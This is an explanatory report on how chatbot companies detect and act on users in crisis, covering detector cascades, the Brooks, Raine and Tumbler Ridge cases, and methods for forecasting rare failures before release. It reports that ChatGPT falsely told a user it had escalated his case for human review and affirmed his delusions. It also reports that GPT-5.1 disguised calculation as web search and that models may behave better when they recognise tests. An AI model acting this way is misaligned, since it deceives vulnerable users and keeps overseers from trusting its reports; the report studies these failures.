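Few labelled examples existed, so the team generated 47,062 chatbot responses and had a language model label them. These labels agreed with a human annotator's 92.4% of the time, on a sample chosen to include enough examples of each behaviour. The most precise detector was a two-stage cascade. A low-compute classifier screened every response, with its threshold set to keep at least 90% of true cases, and a language model then classified only the flagged responses.

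Adding a second check on flagged cases helps with the base-rate problem. In the example with a million users, the looser classifier produced 1,350 correct flags and 9,985 false ones. Suppose the second check also catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would keep 1,215 of the correct flags and about 100 of the false ones, raising precision from 12% to 92% but lowering recall from 90% to 81%. This assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes, but in practice both may well misclassify the same message.

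On the team's test data, the cascade had a precision of 86% and a recall of 76%. These data contain far more of the eight behaviours than ordinary conversations do, so precision should be lower in real use. On conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, the team estimated a precision of 76% for the cascade and 38% for the lightweight classifier alone, with wide margins of error. Role-play was one difficulty, because a detector may mistake a stage direction, such as a character taking someone's hand, for a claim to have a body.

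The researchers also ran the detectors on 10,066 responses from WildChat, a large collection of everyday conversations. The lightweight classifier flagged 3.2% of them, and the language model alone flagged 0.4%. The paper reports 1.5% for the cascade, which is hard to reconcile with the other two figures because the cascade should flag only what the language model confirms. The cascade reduced calls to the language model by 97.1%. Recall on real conversations is unknown because the team checked flagged responses but not a representative sample of the rest.

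In 705 conversations linked to delusions, once the cascade had detected one of the behaviours in a response, it was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to detect the same behaviour in the next. This is the most useful finding for monitoring, because it shows that risky behaviour comes in runs, which a company could look for across a conversation. A single flag is much weaker evidence, since an affectionate phrase may be harmless to one user and harmful to another. Akpinar and colleagues warn against using flags to judge individual users, and think the most important next step is to link the chatbot's behaviour to independently assessed outcomes.

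### Who decides what to publish

OpenAI chose the categories, the definitions and when to publish, and outsiders cannot repeat its count. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* attributes much of the gap in knowledge to the companies' "intentional opacity". The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, says researchers agree that the data they need is hard to get, even when they disagree about methods. It also says that lawsuits are not a reliable way to obtain the data. It accepts that sharing conversations raises serious privacy concerns but considers it riskier to leave the data solely with the companies.

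Companies have begun to share some of this information. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce released MHUsage, a dataset describing how real users talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. OpenAI and Anthropic provided anonymised information about these conversations, which Transluce also used to make the simulated users in its own tests more realistic. Transluce published a template of its legal agreements with the companies so readers can judge how independent the work was. Anonymity protects the users, but it also makes it hard to find out what happened to them afterwards.

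Anthropic has let outside partners run queries on its usage data. It paid for the queries and manually reviewed every result for quality problems and risks to privacy or safety before passing it on. Anthropic says it shared the vast majority of the results that described misuse of Claude. Unlike readers of OpenAI's October figures, the partners could choose their own questions, but they still depended on the company to release the answers.

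## Warnings that did not lead to action: the Brooks and Raine conversations

The flagging system behind OpenAI's October 2025 figures can identify conversations in which a user seems to be in danger, but it protects people only if the company acts on the flags. In the three cases in this section, a warning existed, or could easily have existed, and no effective help came. Allan Brooks, a Canadian, developed delusions during three weeks of talking with ChatGPT. Adam Raine, an American teenager, died by suicide. The third case is a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

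### From a flag to a response

Monitoring has four steps:

1. Detect: a classifier, an employee or the user's own complaint marks a conversation as worrying.
2. Triage: a person or a second program discards the false alarms and sorts the rest by urgency.
3. Decide: someone with authority compares the case with a rule, such as the threshold for calling the police.
4. Act: the company changes the chatbot's replies, offers a helpline, alerts a relative, closes the account or calls the police.

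A user in danger gets a response only if all four steps work. If each step works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four work 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66% of the time, and about a third of these users get no response. If any step is missing, none of them do, however good the classifier is. Delays also add up, so flagging a message within a second is little use if a reviewer reads it a week later.

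### Allan Brooks: a signal that reached nobody

Brooks, a 47-year-old with no history of mental illness, came to believe over 21 days in May 2025 that he had discovered a form of mathematics powerful enough to take down the internet, according to Zeff (2025) in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. His conversation with ChatGPT took about 300 hours, Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*. Brooks stopped believing this with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

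With Brooks's permission, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler read the full transcript of more than a million words and published an analysis, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). Adler also ran classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a sample of 200 messages. Futurism reported that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages in the sample showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique.

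Adler ran these tests months after the conversation, so the results are not warnings that OpenAI saw and ignored. Futurism found no sign that OpenAI was using the tools on live conversations. Adler told Fortune that OpenAI had classifiers capable of detecting the problem, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". The chain therefore seems to have failed at the first step.

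The classifiers' usefulness would have depended on how often they mark messages in ordinary conversations, since chatbots routinely agree with people. If they marked 10% of ordinary messages, a single mark would mean very little, but 200 ordinary messages would produce only about 20 marks, compared with more than 170 in the Brooks sample. A company could rank conversations by their share of marked messages and have staff read those at the top. Akpinar and colleagues' finding that risky behaviour comes in runs supports this approach.

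When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". A few hours later it added that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". None of this was true. ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler by email. Such a false promise is dangerous because it can persuade a user that the warning has already reached someone. Adler advises companies to give a chatbot an up-to-date list of its features and to test regularly whether it describes them honestly.

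Brooks doubted ChatGPT's answer and wrote to OpenAI's support staff himself. He described severe psychological harm, offered the full transcripts and warned that other users might not escape in time. The reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. He asked for someone in the safety or legal team and received a general message about chatbots making mistakes. He tried a third time, attaching files of excerpts, and got no further. In this second chain, the failure was in triage, since the user had already identified and documented the fault. Adler has some sympathy for OpenAI here, because support staff receive an enormous number of questions and many staff aren't trained to help users in crisis.

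OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT. The company said it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress and had begun to encourage breaks in long sessions.

### Adam Raine: what the family alleges and what OpenAI answers

Adam Raine was 16 when he died on 11 April 2025, according to AI Humanist, a newsletter whose author read the full legal complaint. A chatbot safety law, Adam's Law, is now named after him. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI that August, according to PolitiFact. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide and discouraged him from asking his family for help. They also allege that OpenAI's system flagged multiple messages for self-harm but the company did not intervene, according to a summary on the technology site Hashe. These remain allegations. If the last one is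 true, detection worked and every later step failed, which is the reverse of what seems to have happened with the classifiers in Brooks's case.

OpenAI answers that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats, which need more context, and that its response to the court includes "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". It also argues that he had risk factors before he used ChatGPT and that he broke the company's terms of use. Earlier risk factors matter a great deal to whether ChatGPT caused his death, but less to whether OpenAI should have noticed that he was at risk, because a monitoring system is meant to find users at risk whatever the source of that risk.

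A company can flag messages about self-harm and do nothing, because a classifier can score every message without anyone being assigned to read the scores. According to the New York Times investigation in the Khaleej Times, OpenAI's investigators were at the time looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and had not begun to search conversations for self-harm or distress. In a 2024 transparency report for the European Union, OpenAI likewise said it used human investigators for specific kinds of abuse, and gave fraud as its example.

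The chatbot can also lose track of a warning. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people* explains that the oldest messages drop out when a conversation grows longer than the model can process at once. A plan that a user disclosed early on may therefore no longer affect the replies. The safety notes that OpenAI introduced in 2026 address a related problem, the loss of warnings between conversations. OpenAI reports that in its own tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, the notes improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain errors about the user.

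No court has yet ruled on the claims about Adam Raine. On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Brooks has also sued, and the court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists his case alongside theirs. Coordination means that one judge handles the evidence and legal questions the cases share, but it does not decide whether the claims are true. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the families' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

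*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that on 14 October four more people or families sued the company in San Francisco, and eight state attorneys general filed separate suits accusing it of making unfounded claims about safety. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible. Evidence exchanged before trial could show which messages OpenAI's system flagged, when, and whether anyone read them.

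### The people who read the flags

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* says the "tiny group" assigned to review millions of ChatGPT messages cannot keep up with the disturbing content. A woman the article calls Sarah used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that "a small team" reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others.

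A rough calculation shows how a small review team falls behind. In the previous section's example, the better of two classifiers produced about 1.9 million flags for suicidal planning a week. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each flag and works 35 hours a week can read 420 flags. Reading every flag would take about 4,500 reviewers, while a team of ten would read 4,200 flags, or about 0.2%. If the team read flags in order of arrival, the wait would grow every week. The team therefore has to let a program choose which flags to read first, and a mistake by that program can hide a case as completely as if it had never been flagged.

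The team's remit matters as much as its size. Under the system OpenAI described in August 2025, human reviewers looked at threats to other people, and could ban an account or refer an imminent threat to the police. Suicidal users got a response from ChatGPT itself, which was trained to direct them to professional help and, in the US, to the 988 crisis line. OpenAI described no separate way for a person to step in if the chatbot began to respond badly, as the Raines allege it did with their son.

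### Tumbler Ridge: a decision not to call the police

The German broadcaster DW reports that on 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), described what happened in a letter to Canada's minister for AI on 26 February. In June 2025 an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". The conversations described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic. Employees had urged OpenAI's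 leaders to alert the police, but the leaders declined, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Christian in *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter's Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident*. O'Leary's letter mentions no such disagreement.

Detection and triage worked in this case, and the failure came in the decision that followed. OpenAI's threshold was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to an Associated Press report in The Republic. A rule that requires imminence will tend to exclude early warnings, which leave the most time to intervene. Someone who writes about violence in June and attacks in February may not have been planning anything imminent in June.

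The ban achieved little because the attacker had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI's system for catching returning users missed it, and the company found it only after her name became public. A ban also makes monitoring harder, since the company can no longer track the user unless it recognises the next account.

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026). According to the provincial government, OpenAI met with its officials the day after the shooting, at a prearranged meeting, and did not mention the shooter's account. Seek Your Sounds reports that OpenAI asked those officials for an RCMP contact a day later.

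The letter sets out several changes:

- OpenAI may now refer a user who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, if there may still be a risk of imminent violence.
- Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases.
- Canadian police will have a direct point of contact at the company.
- OpenAI will improve its detection of banned users who open new accounts, and will periodically review the thresholds in its automated systems.

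O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered it today. But she also wrote that the work with experts on the new criteria took place "several months ago", so some of the criteria may have been in force before the attack. If so, reviewing the accounts banned under the earlier, stricter rule might have brought this one to the RCMP in time.

Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack, because that would also have depended on what the police did. Outsiders can't judge the new rule without knowing how many other accounts OpenAI refers to the police under it and how many of those users pose a real danger. OpenAI has promised to work with Canada on transparency about its referrals. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, and the premier of British Columbia, David Eby, called the apology "necessary,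 and yet grossly insufficient". Victims' families have filed seven lawsuits, according to the news aggregator Particle News.

Warnings can also come from people outside the conversation. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, but her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. A judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand over the chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. A company that records when each outside warning arrives and who handles it could settle such a dispute quickly.

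### Whom should a company tell?

The possible responses differ in how much good they do when a flag is right and how much harm they do when it is wrong. Let p be the probability that a flag is right, B the harm that a response prevents if it is, and C the harm it causes if it isn't. Responding is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose that showing a helpline number to the right person does 100 times as much good as showing it to the wrong person does harm. The threshold is then 1/101, or about 1%. If a police visit to the right person does twice as much good as a visit to the wrong person does harm, the threshold is 1/3, or about 33%. These ratios are invented, but they illustrate why the same flag can justify showing a helpline number but not sending the police. Only 12% of the flags from the looser classifier in the previous section were correct, which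 is above the helpline threshold but well below the one for a police visit.

A helpline number is easy to provide, but it may not be enough. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, discussed her suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT for months before her death in February 2025. The chatbot recommended the 988 line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a person trained to assess suicide risk. An opinion article in Undark (2025) argues that companies should build that transfer to a human into the product.

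Relatives and friends can do things a helpline cannot, such as staying with the person. In August 2025 OpenAI was exploring a way for teenagers, with their parents' oversight, to name a trusted emergency contact whom ChatGPT could help them reach, according to a passage quoted by Reece (2025). A contact chosen in advance raises fewer privacy objections because the user agreed to it while calm. Alerting parents is a harder case because, although most would want to know, some teenagers are in distress because of what happens at home, and an alert could make that worse. ChatGPT's parental alerts also failed to arrive in tests, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

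The police can reach someone within minutes, but an encounter with them can be dangerous. Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with schizoaffective disorder, told ChatGPT in April 2025 that he planned violence. His father called the police the same day, hoping they would take his son for a psychiatric evaluation. According to Nolan, Taylor reportedly charged at the officers, who shot him dead. A referral from OpenAI could end the same way as the father's call. OpenAI cites the distress that police visits can cause as a reason to avoid making too many referrals.

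Many users also object to having their conversations read at all. When OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it scanned conversations and might report some of them, coverage such as Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police* raised privacy concerns. Users who fear being reported may stop confiding in the chatbot. They would then not be given even a helpline number, and the company would get no warning. The size of this effect is hard to measure because the data doesn't show what users chose not to say.

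This objection assumes that confiding in a chatbot helps. Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes that talking to ChatGPT kept her daughter from opening up to other people. If that is common, some loss of trust in chatbots would be a benefit. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association points to a different group, people who feel they would burden others and turn to a chatbot because it does not judge them. A strict reporting rule could leave them with nobody to talk to. The best policy depends on which group is larger.

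### A therapist's duty to warn

Therapists have faced this conflict for decades. In 1969 a patient at the University of California told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, who briefly detained the man and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The duty now applies in California when a patient makes a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, and a therapist can meet it by making reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police. Other states have different rules, and some permit a warning without requiring it.

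OpenAI's new criteria go further than the California rule in one respect, because the company may make a referral even when the user has named no target. But a therapist knows who the patient is, can ask what a remark meant, and sees few enough patients to think about each one. OpenAI's reviewers have never met the users whose messages they read, and may not know their real names or locations. ChatGPT can ask a follow-up question, but the reviewers have to judge from what the user wrote.

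The duty to warn is also mainly about danger to others. In 1978 a California appeals court declined to extend it to warning the parents of a patient who had died by suicide. Therapists still owe a suicidal patient competent care, which may include arranging hospital treatment, but they have more discretion over whom to tell. *Tarasoff* is therefore a closer precedent for the Tumbler Ridge case than for Adam Raine's.

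Rottenberg's therapist did not know that she was suicidal and so could not act on it. Altman has said that experts remain unsure how best to handle such crises. Reiley rejected that answer, Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*. She wants OpenAI to give researchers access to the conversations of users who have died. Her daughter's conversations run to almost 1,800 pages, and researchers could look in such records for points at which a different response might have helped.

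## Forecasting rare failures before release: Anthropic's and OpenAI's methods

Monitoring catches a failure only after it has reached a user. Before release, a developer must estimate how often each foreseeable failure will happen, but by the rule of three, ordinary tests are too small to rule out the rarest failures. Researchers at Anthropic measure how close a model comes to failing on a small set of test queries and extrapolate to a larger number of queries. OpenAI reruns real conversations with the new model and counts the failures. Two academic groups have found ways to make rare failures happen more often in testing and still estimate how often they would otherwise occur.

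### Anthropic's method: how close each query comes to a failure

A test normally records only whether the model's answer to a query was acceptable, not how likely a bad answer was. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures that likelihood as the query's elicitation probability, the chance that any one answer to it shows the bad behaviour. If a model answers a query 10,000 times and three answers are bad, the query's elicitation probability is about 0.0003. Two queries that each received one safe answer may have elicitation probabilities of one in a billion and one in a hundred, and a developer should worry far more about the second.

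Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. The top 1% of queries then have probabilities of at least Q(100), and Q(100,000) is roughly the highest probability to expect among 100,000 queries. A tester with 1,000 queries can estimate Q(100) directly from the results but has to forecast Q(100,000).

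The forecast needs a scale on which the highest values follow a simple pattern. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. The inner part, −log p, turns a tiny probability into a manageable positive number (one in a million becomes 13.8). The outer part rescales that number so that the score can be any real number, with higher scores still meaning higher risk.

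Now let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that among the highest scores the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random values tends towards one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the share above a value x is

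S(x) = 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(x − μ)/β)

and μ and β set the distribution's location and spread. When x is large, ε is tiny and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε. The logarithm of the share is then −x/β + μ/β, which is a straight line with a = −1/β and b = μ/β. Jones and colleagues have no proof that chatbot failures belong to this type. They argue from an analogy with the regular way in which language models improve with more training, and then check the line against data.

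The line is fitted to the ten highest scores in the test. With m test queries, the estimated share of queries that score at least as high as the i-th highest score is i/(m + 1). Ordinary least squares then gives the line's coefficients, a and b.

By definition, one query in n reaches the score Qψ(n), so the share at that score is 1/n. Putting this into the equation of the line gives

log(1/n) = aQψ(n) + b

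−log n = aQψ(n) + b

Qψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues print the last line with −b where +b should stand, which does not follow from the line before it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the correct form. Undoing the two logarithms turns the score back into a probability:

−log Q(n) = exp(−Qψ(n)) = exp(b/a) × n^(1/a)

Since 1/a is negative, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. This regularity makes the forecast possible.

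### A worked example

Suppose that the top 1% of test queries reach an elicitation probability p of 10^-6 and the top 0.1% reach 10^-4. Then −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the trend holds, it falls by a third of its current value each time the top fraction becomes ten times smaller.

| Number of queries | −log p | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
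| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

A tester who ran 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly have seen no failure, but the worst of 100,000 queries is expected to fail about once in 60 attempts.

The example also shows why the score needs two logarithms. With only one, the probability would rise a hundredfold at each step, reaching 100% at 100,000 queries and an impossible 10,000% at a million. The sign of b also matters. Here a is about −5.7 and b about −19.5, and the formula as printed would give the worst of 100,000 queries a probability of 99.6%. The published forecasts were much more accurate than that, so the sign error is probably only in the printed equation.

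In ordinary use a chatbot answers each query once, and the developer wants to know the chance of at least one bad answer among all of them. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of getting at least one bad answer can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. In the example, the worst of the 100,000 queries has a 1.7% chance of a bad answer, but the chance of at least one bad answer across all of them is roughly 10%.

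### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects and had a language model write 100,000 queries on each. They made forecasts from a small part of these queries and compared them with the results on a larger part, which stood in for real use. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all from 2024.

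When researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of query-set sizes, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A developer who relies on one forecast cannot tell whether it is within a factor of ten.

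Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. Forecasts made by fitting a line to the top ten scores were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate in a single step. But a chatbot can give the same harmful information in many different words. In a smaller and more realistic test, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each query at least 100 times, and the researchers searched the answers for a telltale keyword. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the cases in which some query in the larger set produced the keyword in half of its answers, though no test query had.

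None of the experiments involved distressed users. The longest extrapolation covered only three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to ChatGPT's 2.5 billion prompts a day would cover more than six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but checking this would take millions or billions of queries. They also suggest that developers could use it after release, tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far to forecast how long the system can keep running at low risk.

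### When the line misleads

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real prompts from WildChat labeled "toxic" and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven openly available models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, and the forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven.

Their analysis identifies three sources of forecast error. Chance differences in which queries land in the test set tend to push forecasts up. If the true pattern curves away from a straight line, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. The most serious problem is a rare kind of query that the test set lacks. In one experiment, 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised to break the model. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, in which case the line describes only the milder prompts. A set of 891 has a 94% chance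 of containing at least one.

Crisis conversations are also rare in ordinary traffic. If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, as OpenAI estimated, a random sample of 1,000 messages has a 61% chance of containing none. A developer who wants to forecast failures in crises should therefore draw test queries from crisis conversations alone, and set n to the number of those conversations instead of the total.

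Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast, by training it until its highest scores follow the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60, and also lowered the worst-case risk. The training needs a safeguard. In an early version without one, the forecasts improved but the highest probability that a model would leak a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The language models had at most 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the training would work on a large commercial chatbot.

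### OpenAI's method: replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a more direct approach. They avoid extrapolation by using a very large test set drawn from real use. The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing account details and identifying information. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
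2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have an automated grader count how often each known kind occurs. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. All four releases were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. The team tracked 20 kinds of failure, from hateful content to lying about tool use.

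The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were the fairest test, because the team registered them before looking at the outcomes. It registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after release but one day before anyone on the team examined the results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across these releases. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The method was also good at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. The team compared it with OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of prompts that earlier models had handled badly. These tests cover nine kinds of prohibited content, and in 13 cases the real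 rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of the 13 cases (92%), while the existing tests did so in seven (54%). Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the simulation was right on all of them.

It was harder to beat the much simpler forecast that each failure will be as common in the new model as in the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. Rates changed substantially in 11 categories, and the simulation did better in eight of those, but a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change substantially.

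The three categories closest to a mental health crisis are less encouraging. The table gives failures per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

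In all three cases, the old model's rate was closer to the real rate than the simulation's estimate was. Emotional dependence is the most worrying case, because the real rate rose to 2.5 times its previous level while the simulation predicted a slight fall.

The table also gives failure rates in real traffic, which OpenAI's October 2025 announcement lacked. If 3.7 in 100,000 applied to all of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts, it would mean about 92,500 unsafe replies on self-harm a day. That figure is only an illustration, because the sample excludes business accounts, conversations with attached files, temporary chats, models that answer without reasoning first, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People may well choose a temporary chat for their most sensitive problems, so the sample could underrepresent users in crisis.

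### What replaying adds to ordinary tests

Replayed conversations can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. GPT-5.1 introduced what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, which is doing arithmetic in the web browser tool while presenting it as a search. Williams and colleagues found that their automated search would have caught this before release. They know of no other new kind of misaligned behaviour in the period, so the evidence that the method can find unanticipated faults is thin. General sycophancy, which OpenAI's tests missed in April 2025, is not among the 20 categories either, so the automated search would have had to discover it without being told to look for it.

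A second advantage of simulated conversations is that the model is less likely to recognise them as tests. A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users. When the team asked GPT-5.2 which conversations were tests, it identified at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations. It labelled only 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4% for real ones.

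The largest errors came mainly from technical differences between the simulation and the live service. The team showed this by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, where a perfect simulation would have reproduced the real failure rates. For calculator hacking, the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, an error of a factor of about 21. Without these differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI expects to reduce these errors and already uses the method for new models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts of misaligned behaviour based on simulations of the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent.

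Outside researchers cannot access ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the study with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. Its users had agreed to publish their chats in return for free access to older models in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Using the public conversations, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method is too imprecise to settle a close comparison, but an outsider could use it to notice if a company's published forecast were wrong by a factor of ten.

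### Why replaying misses the rarest failures

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The team used about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2 to forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour. A failure with a rate of one in 200,000 would appear once on average in a sample of that size, and 37% of such samples would not contain it. Even the self-harm forecast of 5.5 per 100,000 corresponds to about 11 replies, and chance alone could easily change that count by a third.

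The sample provides almost no information about rarer failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has a 90% chance of missing it. A developer could replay more conversations, but detecting failures that are ten times rarer takes ten times as much computing. They suggest deliberately oversampling risky conversations in future versions and then correcting for the bias.

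### Sampling where failures are common

Angell and colleagues' shortcut, which samples from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, applies this idea to the model's answers. To make the unsafe version, they compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and add the difference to its calculations while it writes. They then weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it:

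estimated probability = (1/k) × the sum, over the harmful answers, of (probability under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe version)

where k is the total number of answers. Suppose that the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version does so half the time. In 500 answers, the original model would probably produce no harmful ones. The unsafe version would produce about 250, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which is correct. In practice each answer has its own weight, and the estimates become unreliable if the two versions differ too much. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than they would have with ordinary sampling.

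They also tested the method on sycophancy, using 20 harmless but leading questions. This test is closer to the failures in this report than their tests with harmful requests are. The savings were larger than for made-up facts because sycophantic answers were rarer.

The method can supply the elicitation probabilities that Anthropic's forecasts need, without the fixed sentence that Jones and colleagues used as a stand-in. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes the same combination for another sampling technique. Angell and colleagues tested the idea on 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests. Estimates from 30% of them predicted well how likely the worst of the others was to exceed various levels of risk. In one extreme case, a request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in 8 million for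 the original wording and 28% for the most dangerous of 25 rewordings.

The main obstacle is access. Making the unsafe version requires the model's internal parameters, so outsiders cannot use the method on ChatGPT or Claude.

### RareTrap: one tiny probability as a product of larger ones

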